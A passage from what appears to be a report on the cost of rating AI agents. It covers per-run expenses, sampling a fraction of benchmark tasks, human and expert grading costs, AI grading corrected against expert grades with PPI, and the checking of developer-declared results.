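These sums grow quickly with repeats and updates. At $2,200 per run, testing 20 agents every month with five attempts at each task would cost $2.64 million a year, more than a tenth of the Youth AI Safety Institute's budget. Cheaper models would reduce only part of this cost. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) found that in two agent benchmarks, 34 and 41 per cent of the testing time went on the simulated websites, tools and users the agent interacts with.

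Some researchers already sample for this reason. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which tests language models in simulated worlds with several agents, ran the cheaper models on the full benchmark but ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on only a tenth of it. The researchers matched the make-up of the smaller set to that of the full one, much as Euro NCAP matches its draw to the mix of predicted colours.

Sampling saves the most when tests need human participants, because their sessions can't be sped up and each person can attend only one at a time. If each session took an hour and cost $20, running the full office grid of 2,000 sessions would cost $40,000 for every version of the agent, compared with $2,000 for a sample of 100. Expert grading would cost even more. If an expert took half an hour to judge each result and charged $150 an hour, grading the full grid would cost $150,000, compared with $7,500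 for the sample.

Expert grading is limited by access to the same experts as well as by money. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares language models with experts on executives' decisions, notes that a different group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Newer models become harder to add over time because the organisers lose access to the original experts. A rating body that needs only 100 judgements for each agent has a better chance of keeping the same experts.

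When running the agent is cheap but judging the results is expensive, the rating body can run all 2,000 cells, have an AI model grade every result, and ask experts to grade a random 100. It then uses PPI to correct the AI model's grades based on the experts' grades. The developer doesn't need to declare any figures, so it has none to inflate.

Declared results are most useful for long tasks, where each run is expensive. If an agent worked for several days on each task and a run cost $500, the full grid would cost $1 million and a sample of 100 runs would cost $50,000. The developer has probably run many similar tasks while building the agent, so it can predict results at little extra cost. With only 100 runs, though, the rating body could check the claimed success rate far better than a claim that the agent almost never does harm.
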